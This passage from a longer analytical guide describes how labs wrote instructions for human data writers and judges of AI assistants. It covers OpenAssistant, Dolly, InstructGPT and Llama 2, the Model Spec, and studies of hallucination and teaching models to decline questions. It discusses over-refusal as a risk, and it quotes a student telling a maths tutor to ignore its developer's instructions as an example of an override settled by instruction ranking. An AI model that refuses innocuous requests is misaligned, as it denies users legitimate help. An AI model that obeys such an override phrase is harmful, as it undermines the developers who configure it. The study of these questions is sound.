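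LAION told the volunteers who wrote replies to ask what the user meant if a request was unclear, and not to answer if the answer might contradict another reading of the prompt. But it also told the volunteers who wrote prompts not to submit any without a clear request, and had labellers mark those that were submitted anyway. This kept the data tidy but removed most of the occasions for asking a good question. A developer that wants an assistant to ask for clarification has to commission vague prompts.

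OpenAssistant's website also stopped a conversation if more than 25 people declined to reply to a message in it.

### Copied text and text from chatbots

Both open projects restricted where an answer's words could come from. LAION forbade volunteers to paste text from other sources, particularly ChatGPT, "without editing". That qualification weakens the rule, because someone could paste a ChatGPT answer, change a few words and claim to have followed it.

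Databricks' ban on generative AI had no such exception, because the company was trying to avoid OpenAI's terms. The first version of Dolly was trained on data that a Stanford team had produced with OpenAI's service. Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE that when people asked whether they could use it commercially, the answer was "unfortunately 'no'". One employee pasting text from ChatGPT could have caused the same problem again. Wikipedia was a safer source, since its licence allows commercial reuse if the new work credits the source and carries the same licence. Databricks released the dataset on those terms.

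Pasting text from a chatbot also causes a problem unrelated to law. The text has that chatbot's default persona, including its apologies and favourite phrases, so a developer that pays people to write in its own style gets another chatbot's style instead.

Databricks' rules on sources had gaps too. The brief for open questions allowed questions that required a search, but the general rule barred employees from using most of the web. The briefs also didn't require employees to put Wikipedia's facts in their own words. The recorded answer to "Who is Thomas Jefferson?" opens with the same sentence as the Wikipedia passage supplied with the question, so the model learns to copy the passage when the user may have wanted a shorter answer.

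Banning writers from using chatbots does not keep chatbot text out of a model's training data if developers add other datasets. For one of its models, the OpenAssistant team mixed its volunteers' conversations with other public datasets. Of roughly 88,400 training examples, about 17,000 came from Vicuna's dataset of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and another 9,500 were coding exercises written by an OpenAI model. Together these made up about 30% of the mix, compared with 34% for the volunteers' conversations. The ban still let the team publish a mostly human dataset and then choose what to add. But anyone judging an assistant's manner by its writers' guide should first find out how much of the training data those writers produced.

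### Training and checking the writers

OpenAI put InstructGPT's contractors through an onboarding process, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered questions in a shared chat room. In a shared room, everyone can read the answer to a question about one odd prompt, and that answer usually applies to other prompts too. A developer should copy such answers into the guide, or people who join later won't have them.

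A team of content managers at Meta read the annotators' finished answers and approved only those that matched the guidelines. They could fix small grammar or style problems themselves, and they returned answers that needed major changes with an explanation. This review is expensive, but writers learn more from an explanation than from having an answer deleted without comment. Because the reviewers edited some of the answers, their own writing habits also entered the data.

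OpenAssistant could not afford paid reviewers, so its volunteers reviewed one another's messages. Each reply needed three reviews and an acceptance score of at least 0.6. Reviewers marked whether the message was spam and whether it was a bad answer, then rated how well it followed the guidelines. LAION also asked them to research whether the message's facts were right. They completed the full set of labels for every assistant reply but for only about one in ten user follow-ups.

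If each review counts as a yes or a no, a score of 0.6 requires two of the three reviewers to approve. Suppose a reviewer spots a bad reply 80% of the time. A single reviewer would let 20% of bad replies through. Three reviewers let one through only if at least two of them miss the fault, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 0.10$$

The second and third reviews therefore halve the number of bad replies that survive. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which they sometimes won't be. If the guide omits a point or covers it ambiguously, all three reviewers are likely to miss the same fault, and a fourth would not help much.

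### Revising the guide

OpenAI's researchers kept revising the labeling instructions for InstructGPT during the project, as they came to understand better what they wanted to measure and found some instructions confusing or inconsistent.

One of these changes is a good model for others. At first they asked contractors to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. Clearer wording would not have helped, since a rule that depends on facts the writer doesn't have leads to guesses. Instead they asked about things a reader can see on the page, such as whether an output contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

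Revising a guide can also leave it inconsistent. OpenAI published its complete instructions for rating how well a model continues a sentence without being toxic. They first say that the rating for how naturally the text continues runs from 0 to 2, then describe scores of 1, 4 and 7, and later treat 2 as the mark of a plausible output, although 2 is near the bottom of a seven-point scale. Most likely, the researchers changed the scale and missed the other two places. Someone who has not worked on the guide should read it from beginning to end after every change.

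When a developer revises the style guide, demonstrations written under the old version stay in the data. Suppose a guide at first encourages greetings, and 90% of demonstrations open with one. Halfway through, the developer reverses the rule, and the figure for new demonstrations falls to 10%. Half of the whole dataset then opens with a greeting, and the model will greet users roughly half the time. The new rule takes full effect only if the developer rewrites or removes the earlier demonstrations, which is much easier if each one is labeled with the version of the guide its writer used.

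### Whether writers found the instructions clear

OpenAI asked its contractors whether the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Of the 19 who replied, 11 (57.9%) strongly agreed and 8 (42.1%) agreed.

The survey is weak evidence that the instructions were good. About half the team did not reply, and people who found the work confusing may have been less likely to reply or may already have left. Even a random sample of 19 could miss a few unhappy people. If 4 of 40 contractors had found the instructions unclear, such a sample would include none of them about 7% of the time. The survey was anonymous, but the people who ran it also paid the contractors, which may have discouraged criticism.

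Of the 270 OpenAssistant volunteers who answered a similar question about the project's website, 33.7% strongly agreed that it was clear what to do, 47.0% agreed, and 7.8% disagreed to some degree. Only 58.5% felt they could always ask the community and moderators for help. The questions differ, so the gap between the projects may not mean much. But the OpenAssistant figures are more believable for a guide that thousands of strangers used, and volunteers had less reason to be polite.

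Writers can find an instruction clear and still understand it differently from one another. All 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey found the instructions clear, yet members of their team agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement is a matter of taste, which no guide can remove. A developer can test the guide by giving every writer the same 20 awkward prompts and counting how many writers followed each rule. If 20 writers split 9 to 11 on whether to include a warning in an answer about ladders, the rule on warnings needs another example, even if they all find it clear.

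### From a guide for writers to a public specification

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a specification of model behaviour, is a direct successor to these guides. OpenAI intended the first draft, dated 8 May 2024, for researchers and data labelers to use when creating data for training on human feedback. Parts of it came from documentation that OpenAI was already using for that purpose. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in its published form, and was working on ways for models to learn from it directly.

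The draft has three kinds of principle. Objectives are broad aims, such as assisting the user and benefiting humanity. Rules set limits on high-stakes matters, and neither users nor the developers who build on the model can change them. Defaults are how the assistant behaves unless a user or developer asks for something else.

Earlier writers' guides contained defaults, though not under that name. Five of LAION's 26 rules for assistant replies make an exception for users who specifically request something different. If asked, a volunteer could drop the friendly tone or leave in typos. OpenAI later separated defaults from rules, so writers no longer have to work out for each instruction whether a user may change it.

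OpenAI also explained why it needs defaults. If someone asks for code and gives no other guidance, the assistant could add a chatty explanation or return only runnable code. OpenAI argues that the best choice is hard to derive from a principle like "helpfulness", and that users benefit when the choice stays the same over time. Choosing between the two answers to the kilogram question poses the same problem.

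The draft also specifies where the answer will appear, information that InstructGPT's writers lacked. A setting called "interactive" marks whether a person is reading. If it is on, the assistant may chat, format its text and ask clarifying questions. If it is off, because another program will process the output, the assistant should return exactly what was requested and go ahead without asking questions, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. The same request can therefore have two different correct demonstrations. In one of OpenAI's examples, the setting determines whether a short answer or a longer one is better.

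Ranking instructions by authority is also new. When instructions conflict, the assistant follows OpenAI's first, then the developer's, then the user's, and gives the least weight to text returned by tools such as a web browser. The guides of 2022 and 2023 had little need for a ranking because the people writing demonstrations mostly saw one person's request. A writer today may have to demonstrate an answer to a user who wants one thing in an application whose developer has asked for another.

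### Teaching the specification to the model

Supervised fine-tuning needs answers, but a specification contains mostly rules and only a few answers. Writers read the guide and wrote answers that followed it, and developers have since found ways to have a model do this.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, published such a method, constitutional AI, in December 2022. The company gave a model a short list of written principles, which it called a constitution. The model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers, so the model had in effect written its own demonstrations. Next, the model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. Its choices replaced people's rankings on harmlessness, but people still ranked answers for helpfulness.

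OpenAI described its own version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024, for models that reason at length before they answer. It works in several steps:

1. OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant safety rules, and the model reasons about which rules apply before it answers.
2. Another model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on this reasoning and these answers, but leaves the rules out of the prompt, so the model has to learn their content.
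4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the scoring model supplying the rewards.

No person writes a demonstration at any of these steps, so the quality of the data depends heavily on the rules and on how well the scoring model applies them.

Both companies have kept revising their texts. OpenAI published a much longer Model Spec in February 2025 and updated it several times that year. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document, written mainly for Claude to read, much of which explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example answers and rankings of possible answers, the two kinds of data that InstructGPT's contractors produced.

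Writing a guide for a model is in some ways easier than writing one for a team of contractors. A model can process a text far longer than 26 rules, and fatigue and turnover aren't a problem. But a model can't ask the guide's writers what a sentence means, which is a good reason to explain the purpose of a rule as well as its wording.

Ambiguity also becomes harder to notice when a model writes the examples. When 40 people read an unclear rule, they disagree, and this lowers the agreement rate. A single model may interpret the rule the same way in nearly every example, so the data will look consistent even if the developer never intended that interpretation. A scoring model that shares the interpretation will not catch the error either. A developer can still find such rules by giving the text to several people, or to several different models, and comparing how they respond to the same awkward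 prompts.

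## Deciding between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

On most prompts, a good writer can give an answer that is helpful, true and harmless. A guide also needs a rule for which aim takes priority when they conflict. OpenAI published a detailed rule for this with InstructGPT, but wrote it for people who judged finished outputs, not for those who wrote demonstrations.

### Who the published instructions were for

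Ouyang and colleagues print instructions for only two tasks, judging answers in the final evaluations (an excerpt) and rating toxic continuations. OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), the online repository that accompanies the paper, links to a document for each task and describes the first as instructions for "final evaluations", but lists no guide for writing demonstrations. OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022), a short description of the model and its limits, mentions "detailed instructions for each task" but does not reproduce them.

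Ouyang and colleagues state that researchers gave contractors written instructions for both writing demonstrations and choosing between outputs. The researchers also gave direct feedback on specific examples and talked with the contractors informally, so even the full instructions would not include everything the contractors learned.

OpenAI's writers and judges probably had much the same three aims, since OpenAI asked the writers to consider truth and possible harm even when a prompt did not mention them. But the writers may not have seen the same definitions or examples as the judges. They almost certainly did not work from the published trade-off rule, which puts truthfulness and harmlessness first, because OpenAI told the people who produced its training data to put helpfulness first.

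### The three definitions

OpenAI gave the judges a definition of each aim and examples of behaviour that met it. The table condenses both.

| Aim | Definition | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The output follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task | Clear language; answering the question the user meant, even if they asked it badly; not assuming that "football" means the American game; no rambling |
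| Truthful | The output contains accurate information and does not mislead the user | Summaries that add no details of their own; no made-up facts or conspiracy theories; correcting a false premise |
| Harmless | The output does not harm people, property, the environment, or the institutions and resources that human wellbeing depends on | Kindness and respect; no threats or abuse; no sexual or violent content unless the user asked for it; no bad real-world advice; no promotion of illegal activity |

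The definition of harmlessness is much broader than its examples. A judge can recognize a threat or an insult, but can rarely tell whether a paragraph will damage an institution. The example about sexual and violent content also makes harmlessness depend partly on the request, since a bloody fight scene counts against an answer only if the user didn't ask for one.

The aims also overlap. OpenAI illustrated misleading information with the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" Answering that the reasons are not totally clear would mislead the user, so the assistant should say that the premise is false. That correction is also the most helpful answer. Similarly, an invented figure in a summary makes it both less truthful and less useful. One judge might count the fault once and another twice, which matters when they must follow a rule for weighing one aim against another.

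### The trade-off rule

OpenAI told judges that, in most cases, they should rate a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They should prefer the more helpful output only if three conditions all held:

1. It was much more helpful than the other.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task did not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

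A separate instruction covered outputs that were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Judges had to rank lower the output that was more likely to harm the end user, meaning the people the task would affect most in the real world. If they could not tell, they marked a tie. OpenAI therefore gave neither truthfulness nor harmlessness priority in these comparisons, and judges weighed a false statement by the harm it was likely to do.

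This instruction requires some of the same speculation that led the researchers to drop their question about "potentially harmful" outputs. Judging which of two outputs is more likely to do harm is easier, and the option of a tie helps, but judges who can't see where the text will appear still have to guess.

OpenAI suggested that judges decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task. The question is quick to apply, and most people expect such an assistant to be polite and honest as well as useful. But the answer depends on the judge's own needs, which may differ from the user's.

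*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), a guide partly derived from OpenAI's instructions, asks people only which of two chatbot responses is more helpful, meaning whichever they personally find more useful. It leaves out truthfulness and harmlessness, which makes the work faster and the instructions clearer, but judges who are not asked to check for mistakes may reward a response that is confidently wrong.

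### A travel plan and a medical question

The following prompts and answers are invented. Suppose a user writes, "Plan a Monday in Lisbon for two people who like art."

- **Answer A** is an hour-by-hour plan with seven stops, directions between them and a place for lunch. One of the seven is a museum that is closed on Mondays.
- **Answer B** recommends visiting a few museums and the old town, and advises checking opening days. Everything in it is true.

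Answer A is much more helpful, one mistake in seven stops seems minor, and a day out is not high-stakes. All three conditions hold, so A ranks first, and most people would probably agree.

If the closed museum is on the far side of the city and the couple spend their afternoon getting there, the same single mistake does them much more harm. OpenAI's rule does not specify whether "slightly less truthful" refers to the number of false statements or to their consequences. A judge who counts mistakes would still choose A, while one who considers the wasted afternoon might choose B. A judge who doesn't check the opening days would see no conflict.

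The second user writes, "I take tablets for high blood pressure. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?"

- **Answer A** explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some blood pressure tablets, and suggests asking about paracetamol instead. It adds that a single dose of ibuprofen never hurts anyone, which is too strong.
- **Answer B** tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor before combining medicines, and nothing more.

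The third condition is not met because this is medical advice. So if the judge considers A less truthful or less harmless than B, B ranks first, no matter how much more helpful A is.

It is less clear that B is the more harmless answer. Someone who reads it late at night, when the pharmacy is closed, may take the ibuprofen without knowing there is a risk, whereas A would have told them about the interaction. OpenAI's definition covers harm that an output causes but leaves unclear whether omitting a warning counts. If it does, B may be the more harmful answer, while A contains a false sentence. The rule gives no clear instruction for that case because the separate instruction about harm applies only when the two answers are similarly helpful, and these are not.

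The customer-assistant question doesn't resolve this either. A judge who imagines a shop assistant would prefer "ask the pharmacist", while one who imagines the pharmacist would expect an explanation. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. That avoids some bad judgments, but only if contractors recognize what they don't know.

A demonstration writer has an advantage over a judge because the writer can change the answer. The writer can choose a different museum for the travel plan, and can remove the medical answer's last sentence and add B's advice about the pharmacist. Many conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness disappear once someone has the time and knowledge to correct the mistake. A guide for writers therefore needs to specify what they must check, how long they should spend on it, and whether to omit or qualify a claim they can't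 confirm. It needs a rule on priorities mainly for requests where helping would do harm.

### Ranking more than two answers

OpenAI's judges often had to rank several outputs at once, and the trade-off rule can make a consistent ranking impossible. Suppose a judge scores three equally harmless answers to a low-stakes prompt from 1 to 7 on helpfulness and truthfulness. The judge treats a lead of at least 4 points as "much more helpful" and a gap of at most 2 points as "slightly less truthful".

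| Answer | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 7 |
| Medium | 4 | 6 |
| Detailed | 6 | 5 |

The brief answer beats the medium one because it is more truthful and the medium one is only 2 points more helpful. The medium answer beats the detailed one for the same reason. But the detailed answer beats the brief one because it is 4 points more helpful and only 2 points less truthful. Any order of the three therefore breaks the rule for at least one pair. With different cutoffs, the same problem occurs for other sets of scores, as long as the scale is fine enough.

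The judges gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 before ranking them, so they probably ranked by general impression. This produces a ranking, but two careful judges can resolve the contradiction differently without either misreading the instructions.

A guide can avoid this by setting a minimum standard and then ranking by a single aim. For example, judges could reject any answer with a serious falsehood or a real danger, then order the rest by helpfulness. OpenAI's instructions for rating toxicity come close to this. If all the continuations were plausible, judges had to prioritize differences in toxicity, even when the more toxic one was slightly more plausible. But with a minimum standard, a small difference near the cutoff can move an answer from first place to last, so the guide needs several examples on each side of it.

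### Why OpenAI reversed the order

OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data. In the final evaluations, it had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, "this is what we really care about". Contractors from the same team did both jobs, so they had to switch from one order of priorities to the other.

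The researchers did not use the stricter order in training because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which required difficult design decisions that they left to future work. They thought developers would probably want to configure what a model refuses while it is in use, because applications carry different levels of risk. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would over-generalize and decline innocuous requests.

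Another reason is that the same text can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which would be harmful in a chatbot but could help someone train a program to detect toxicity. Their contractors could not see which use a customer had in mind.

This was a more reasonable choice for OpenAI in early 2022 than it would be for a chatbot that anyone can use. Its direct users were mostly developers, and the company reviewed their applications before they went live, offered filters for unsafe text and monitored for misuse. Even so, only the order of priorities used in training shapes the model. The final evaluation can show that an assistant is too willing to help with something dangerous, but the assistant won't change unless the developer uses the results in further training.

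Testing a model by a stricter standard than it was trained on makes a good result more convincing. Judges who were told to put truth and harmlessness first preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, so they were not simply rewarding the priority used in training. The result also suggests that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness rarely conflict on ordinary prompts.

### What happened to truth and harm

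InstructGPT became more truthful on some tasks even though its training put helpfulness first. On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An invented detail makes a summary less helpful, so even a contractor judging only helpfulness has reason to mark it down. Contractors could also check the summary against the source text. Both safeguards are weaker for open questions, where a false answer can seem helpful to anyone who doesn't know better.

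In a chart in OpenAI's announcement, the model trained only on demonstrations made things up in about 8% of cases, compared with 17% for InstructGPT (somewhat lower than the paper's figure). Adding ranking and reinforcement learning therefore produced a model that people preferred but that made things up more often.

One explanation is that the demonstrations were short, and a model that writes a sentence has fewer chances to invent something than one that writes a paragraph. Ouyang and colleagues raise a similar possibility about toxicity. Their model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic and also the least preferred, perhaps because its answers were very short or degenerate. The change in priorities can't explain the gap, because OpenAI put helpfulness first throughout the labelling of its training data.

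Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their InstructGPT models is that they usually do what the user asks, even when the result could hurt someone. In toxicity tests, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following requests for both respectful and abusive text. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

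The main evaluation could hardly have detected this, because the specific harms that judges looked for, such as violent content, were equally rare for both models on customers' prompts. Judges can only put harmlessness first when the outputs differ in harm, and here they seldom did. Developers who want to know how an order of priorities works in practice have to test it on prompts chosen to create conflicts.

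### The order in other guides

Guides from other projects, and from OpenAI itself three years later, set different priorities.

| Guide | Purpose | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training data | Demonstrations and rankings | Helpfulness |
| InstructGPT, final evaluations | Judging outputs | Truthfulness and harmlessness, with the exception described above |
| OpenAssistant | Labelling and ranking replies | Factual accuracy and helpfulness |
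| Llama 2 | Writing demonstrations | Harmlessness, if the prompt could lead to a problematic answer |
| Lambert, 2023 | Comparing two responses | Helpfulness, the only criterion |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | Setting a model's intended behaviour | OpenAI's own rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's |

Databricks did not rank helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness for its employees, but they had less need for a ranking because they chose their own questions and had little reason to pick dangerous ones.

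Meta's rule for Llama 2 applied to the people writing demonstrations, so it shaped the model directly. It starts from the prompt, whereas OpenAI's trade-off rule starts from the differences between two outputs. Under Meta's rule, a writer decides once whether a request is risky and then knows which aim comes first. The ibuprofen question would trigger the rule, and the Lisbon question would not. But a nervous writer could apply it to almost any prompt, including one about ladders or undercooked chicken, because almost any prompt "could" lead to a problematic answer. Meta's published summary gives no cutoff, although its annotators also had examples of bad answers.

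In the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI lists maximizing helpfulness and minimizing harm among its general principles, but acknowledges that such goals are too broad to dictate what to do when they conflict. It settles conflicts by ranking instructions by authority, as it did in the first draft. OpenAI describes the top-ranked instructions, called platform rules, as mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For instance, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

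The arrangement resembles requiring a minimum standard first and helpfulness second, since the assistant does what people ask unless a higher rule forbids it. It also addresses the 2022 concern that a model's limits should be adjustable, because developers can change the defaults, though not the platform rules.

The 2025 edition also changes whom the assistant is supposed to help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a maths tutor that must give hints rather than solutions, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. Under the definition of helpfulness in the 2022 instructions, a judge who saw only the student's message would probably prefer the full solution. Under the 2025 edition, the assistant should guide the student through the problem, because the developer's instruction outranks the student's.

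The two editions of OpenAI's guidance also lead to different choices on the ibuprofen question. The 2022 exception excluded medical advice, which favoured giving only a referral over a useful answer with a small mistake. The 2025 edition treats incorrect medication dosages as execution errors. It recommends reducing them by avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. A writer following it would correct Answer A rather than submit Answer B.

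When two platform rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction. This gives writers and models a definite answer when nothing else does, but it assumes that doing nothing is the safer mistake. That is not always true, as in the case of the user with a headache who gets no warning about ibuprofen.

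## Instructions on truthfulness and admitting ignorance

Whichever aim a guide puts first, it has to tell writers how to verify a statement and what to write when they can't. Nearly all the rules that OpenAssistant and InstructGPT published on this concern the writer's or judge's knowledge. Later experiments suggest that the model's knowledge matters just as much.

### Rules on sources and uncertainty

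LAION told OpenAssistant's volunteers to present only information that credible sources had verified, and to tell users when something was unverified. Users could override the first rule, for example by asking for speculation. LAION also told volunteers not to dodge a question unless answering it would break a guideline, and not to hide facts to support a particular narrative.

LAION did not define what counts as a credible source. If one newspaper dates a bridge to 1932 and another to 1933, a volunteer could pick a year, write "the early 1930s" or explain the disagreement without clearly breaking the rules. Each choice would teach the model a different habit.

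OpenAI was firmer about questions with a false premise, such as the one about Hillary Clinton. It told InstructGPT's judges to prefer answers that refuted the premise over vague ones.

LAION told rankers to place an honest "I don't know" below a correct reply and above a false one. This order also depends on what a person can check. LAION told volunteers who labelled replies to skip any whose validity they couldn't determine.

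LAION told volunteers not to supply information that the assistant could not access, such as the current weather. A volunteer could look out of the window and write a true answer, but the model would learn from it to describe weather it could not check. The rule was easy to apply because OpenAssistant's model had no access to the weather. For an assistant that can search the web, the demonstration should show it looking up the forecast. It is much harder to write a rule for facts that one model has learned and another has not.

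### When the writer and the model know different things

Researchers often count a model as knowing a fact if it gives the right answer when asked. In an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman discussed the gap between what a model knows and what the person writing its demonstrations knows (announced in Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). The Decoder reports two of his examples. If a demonstration answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi", and the base model already knows this, fine-tuning teaches it to give answers it knows. If another demonstration correctly names the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never learned of the film, fine-tuning teaches it to produce a title even when it doesn't know one.

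In the second case the writer has done nothing wrong, and a reviewer who checked the answer would approve it. Whether it is a good demonstration depends on the model, which neither of them can see into. For any factual question there are four possibilities:

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer knows it and gives it** | Teaches the model to state what it knows | Teaches fabrication |
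| **The writer does not know it and says so** | Teaches needless ignorance | Teaches the model to admit ignorance |

Suppose writers answer 1,000 questions. They know the answer to 90% and the model knows the answer to 70%, and whether the writers know an answer is unrelated to whether the model does. Both know the answer to 630 questions, and neither knows the answer to 30. The writers confidently answer 270 questions that the model can't, and write "I don't know" to 70 that it can.

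The training data therefore pairs "I don't know" with 10% of the questions the model can answer (70 of 700) and 10% of those it can't (30 of 300). Fine-tuning on this data teaches the model to say "I don't know" about one time in ten, whether or not it can answer the question.

Writers and models tend to be ignorant of the same facts, because a fact that few people know tends to appear in few documents. This overlap weakens when writers do research. If a volunteer follows LAION's rule and spends 20 minutes finding an obscure date that neither they nor the model knew, the demonstration teaches the model to fabricate answers. The rule makes the dataset more accurate but may make the model less accurate.

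Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). If people know more than the model, they ask fewer questions than it should, so a model that imitates them asks too few. It then guesses the missing information and proceeds as though it had been told. Gao's main worry was that this failure is silent, since nothing in the output shows that the model guessed. A model that knows more than the people it imitates makes the reverse error and wastes its knowledge, which Gao considered generally less dangerous.

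The gap remains when another model writes the demonstrations. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to make things up more often, because ChatGPT has facts that the small model lacks. The same problem can arise when several models share one set of demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, and an answer that taught the largest to state facts it had learned may have taught the smallest to make things up. The smallest was the only one that did worse than the GPT-3 model of its size on TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that people often answer falsely. That fits the argument, although a single small difference could have other causes.

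The problem mostly disappears when the prompt contains the answer, as in Databricks' tasks based on a Wikipedia passage, because the model then has the same source as the writer.

### Experiments with facts a model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test of Schulman's argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short factual questions with no source text, such as "Where is Paris located?"

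The researchers first tested how reliably the model answered each question. They prompted it with ten different sets of worked examples and, for each set, collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as "highly known" if the most probable answer was right every time, "maybe known" if it was right only some of the time, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

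They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on new questions. They recorded accuracy at two points: when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and after 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer. Three of the datasets contained only one class of fact:

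| Fine-tuning data | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known facts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over facts it did not know, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of questions about the facts it had previously known best, even though all the training answers were correct. It also got worse at other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company.

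Gekhman and colleagues summarize the effect in an equation fitted to results from all their mixtures of known and unknown facts:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the fine-tuning data made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts, and accuracy is in percent. If half the data is unknown, $u$ rises from 0 to 0.5 as the model learns to reproduce all of that half, and the equation predicts a loss of about 4 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

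The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts from the mixed datasets made almost no difference. But a developer can't be sure of stopping in time. Gekhman and colleagues warn that the best time to stop may differ between the many tasks an assistant learns at once. OpenAI trained its model on demonstrations for 16 passes and chose among versions by the reward model's score, which reflects what people preferred. Its data differ too much from those of Gekhman and colleagues to show whether 16 passes were too many.

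Training on "maybe known" facts gave a higher overall score than training only on the facts the model knew best, because it helped the model produce similar facts reliably.

The study used one model and answers of a few words, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in a page of advice containing dozens of facts. Gekhman and colleagues cite similar evidence from Lin and others (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on text written with the help of retrieved documents made it less factual than fine-tuning it on text it had written itself. Gekhman and colleagues also report that Meta's developers aligned Llama 3's fine-tuning examples with what the model had already learned.

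*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, found by Sun and others, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also cites Kang and others (2024), who found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses are confident, the model answers confidently. A developer could use this tendency to teach the model to decline such questions.

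### Teaching a model to decline

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the dataset in which half the questions were unknown. They replaced the answer to each unknown question with "I don't know" and trained again. The table shows their results converted to shares of all the test questions.

| Training data and length | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
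| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The relabelled data cut false answers by more than half. With early stopping, correct answers also fell by about 7 points, so the model was now declining some questions it could have got right. Longer training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers it gave.

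For *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model every question in the training data once and compared each reply with the correct answer. If the two matched, they added "I am sure" to the training answer, and otherwise "I am unsure". They kept the correct answer in both cases, so the model still trained on facts it didn't know, but those answers were labelled unsure.

The R-Tuning study compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The main measure, average precision, is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were on subjects outside the training data. On multiple-choice questions from such subjects, the largest model scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning.

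Zhang and colleagues also asked the models questions that have no answer because they contradict common sense or concern invented concepts. On FalseQA, one set of such questions, the largest model refused 95.9% after R-Tuning, 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 24.1% with no fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made two of the three models less likely to refuse, which is the effect Schulman described, but it made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to refuse.

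These refusal rates come only from questions that deserved a refusal, so a model that was unsure about everything would score 100%. The comparisons of average precision are better evidence that the models learned to tell the two kinds of question apart.

Both methods suggest that a developer who employs writers should put each factual prompt to the base model several times before a writer sees it. If the model answers correctly at least once, the writer can answer normally. If it never does, the developer can drop the prompt, supply a source text with it, or ask for a demonstration that admits ignorance. In the last case, the guide has to explain why a writer who knows the answer should write that the assistant doesn't.

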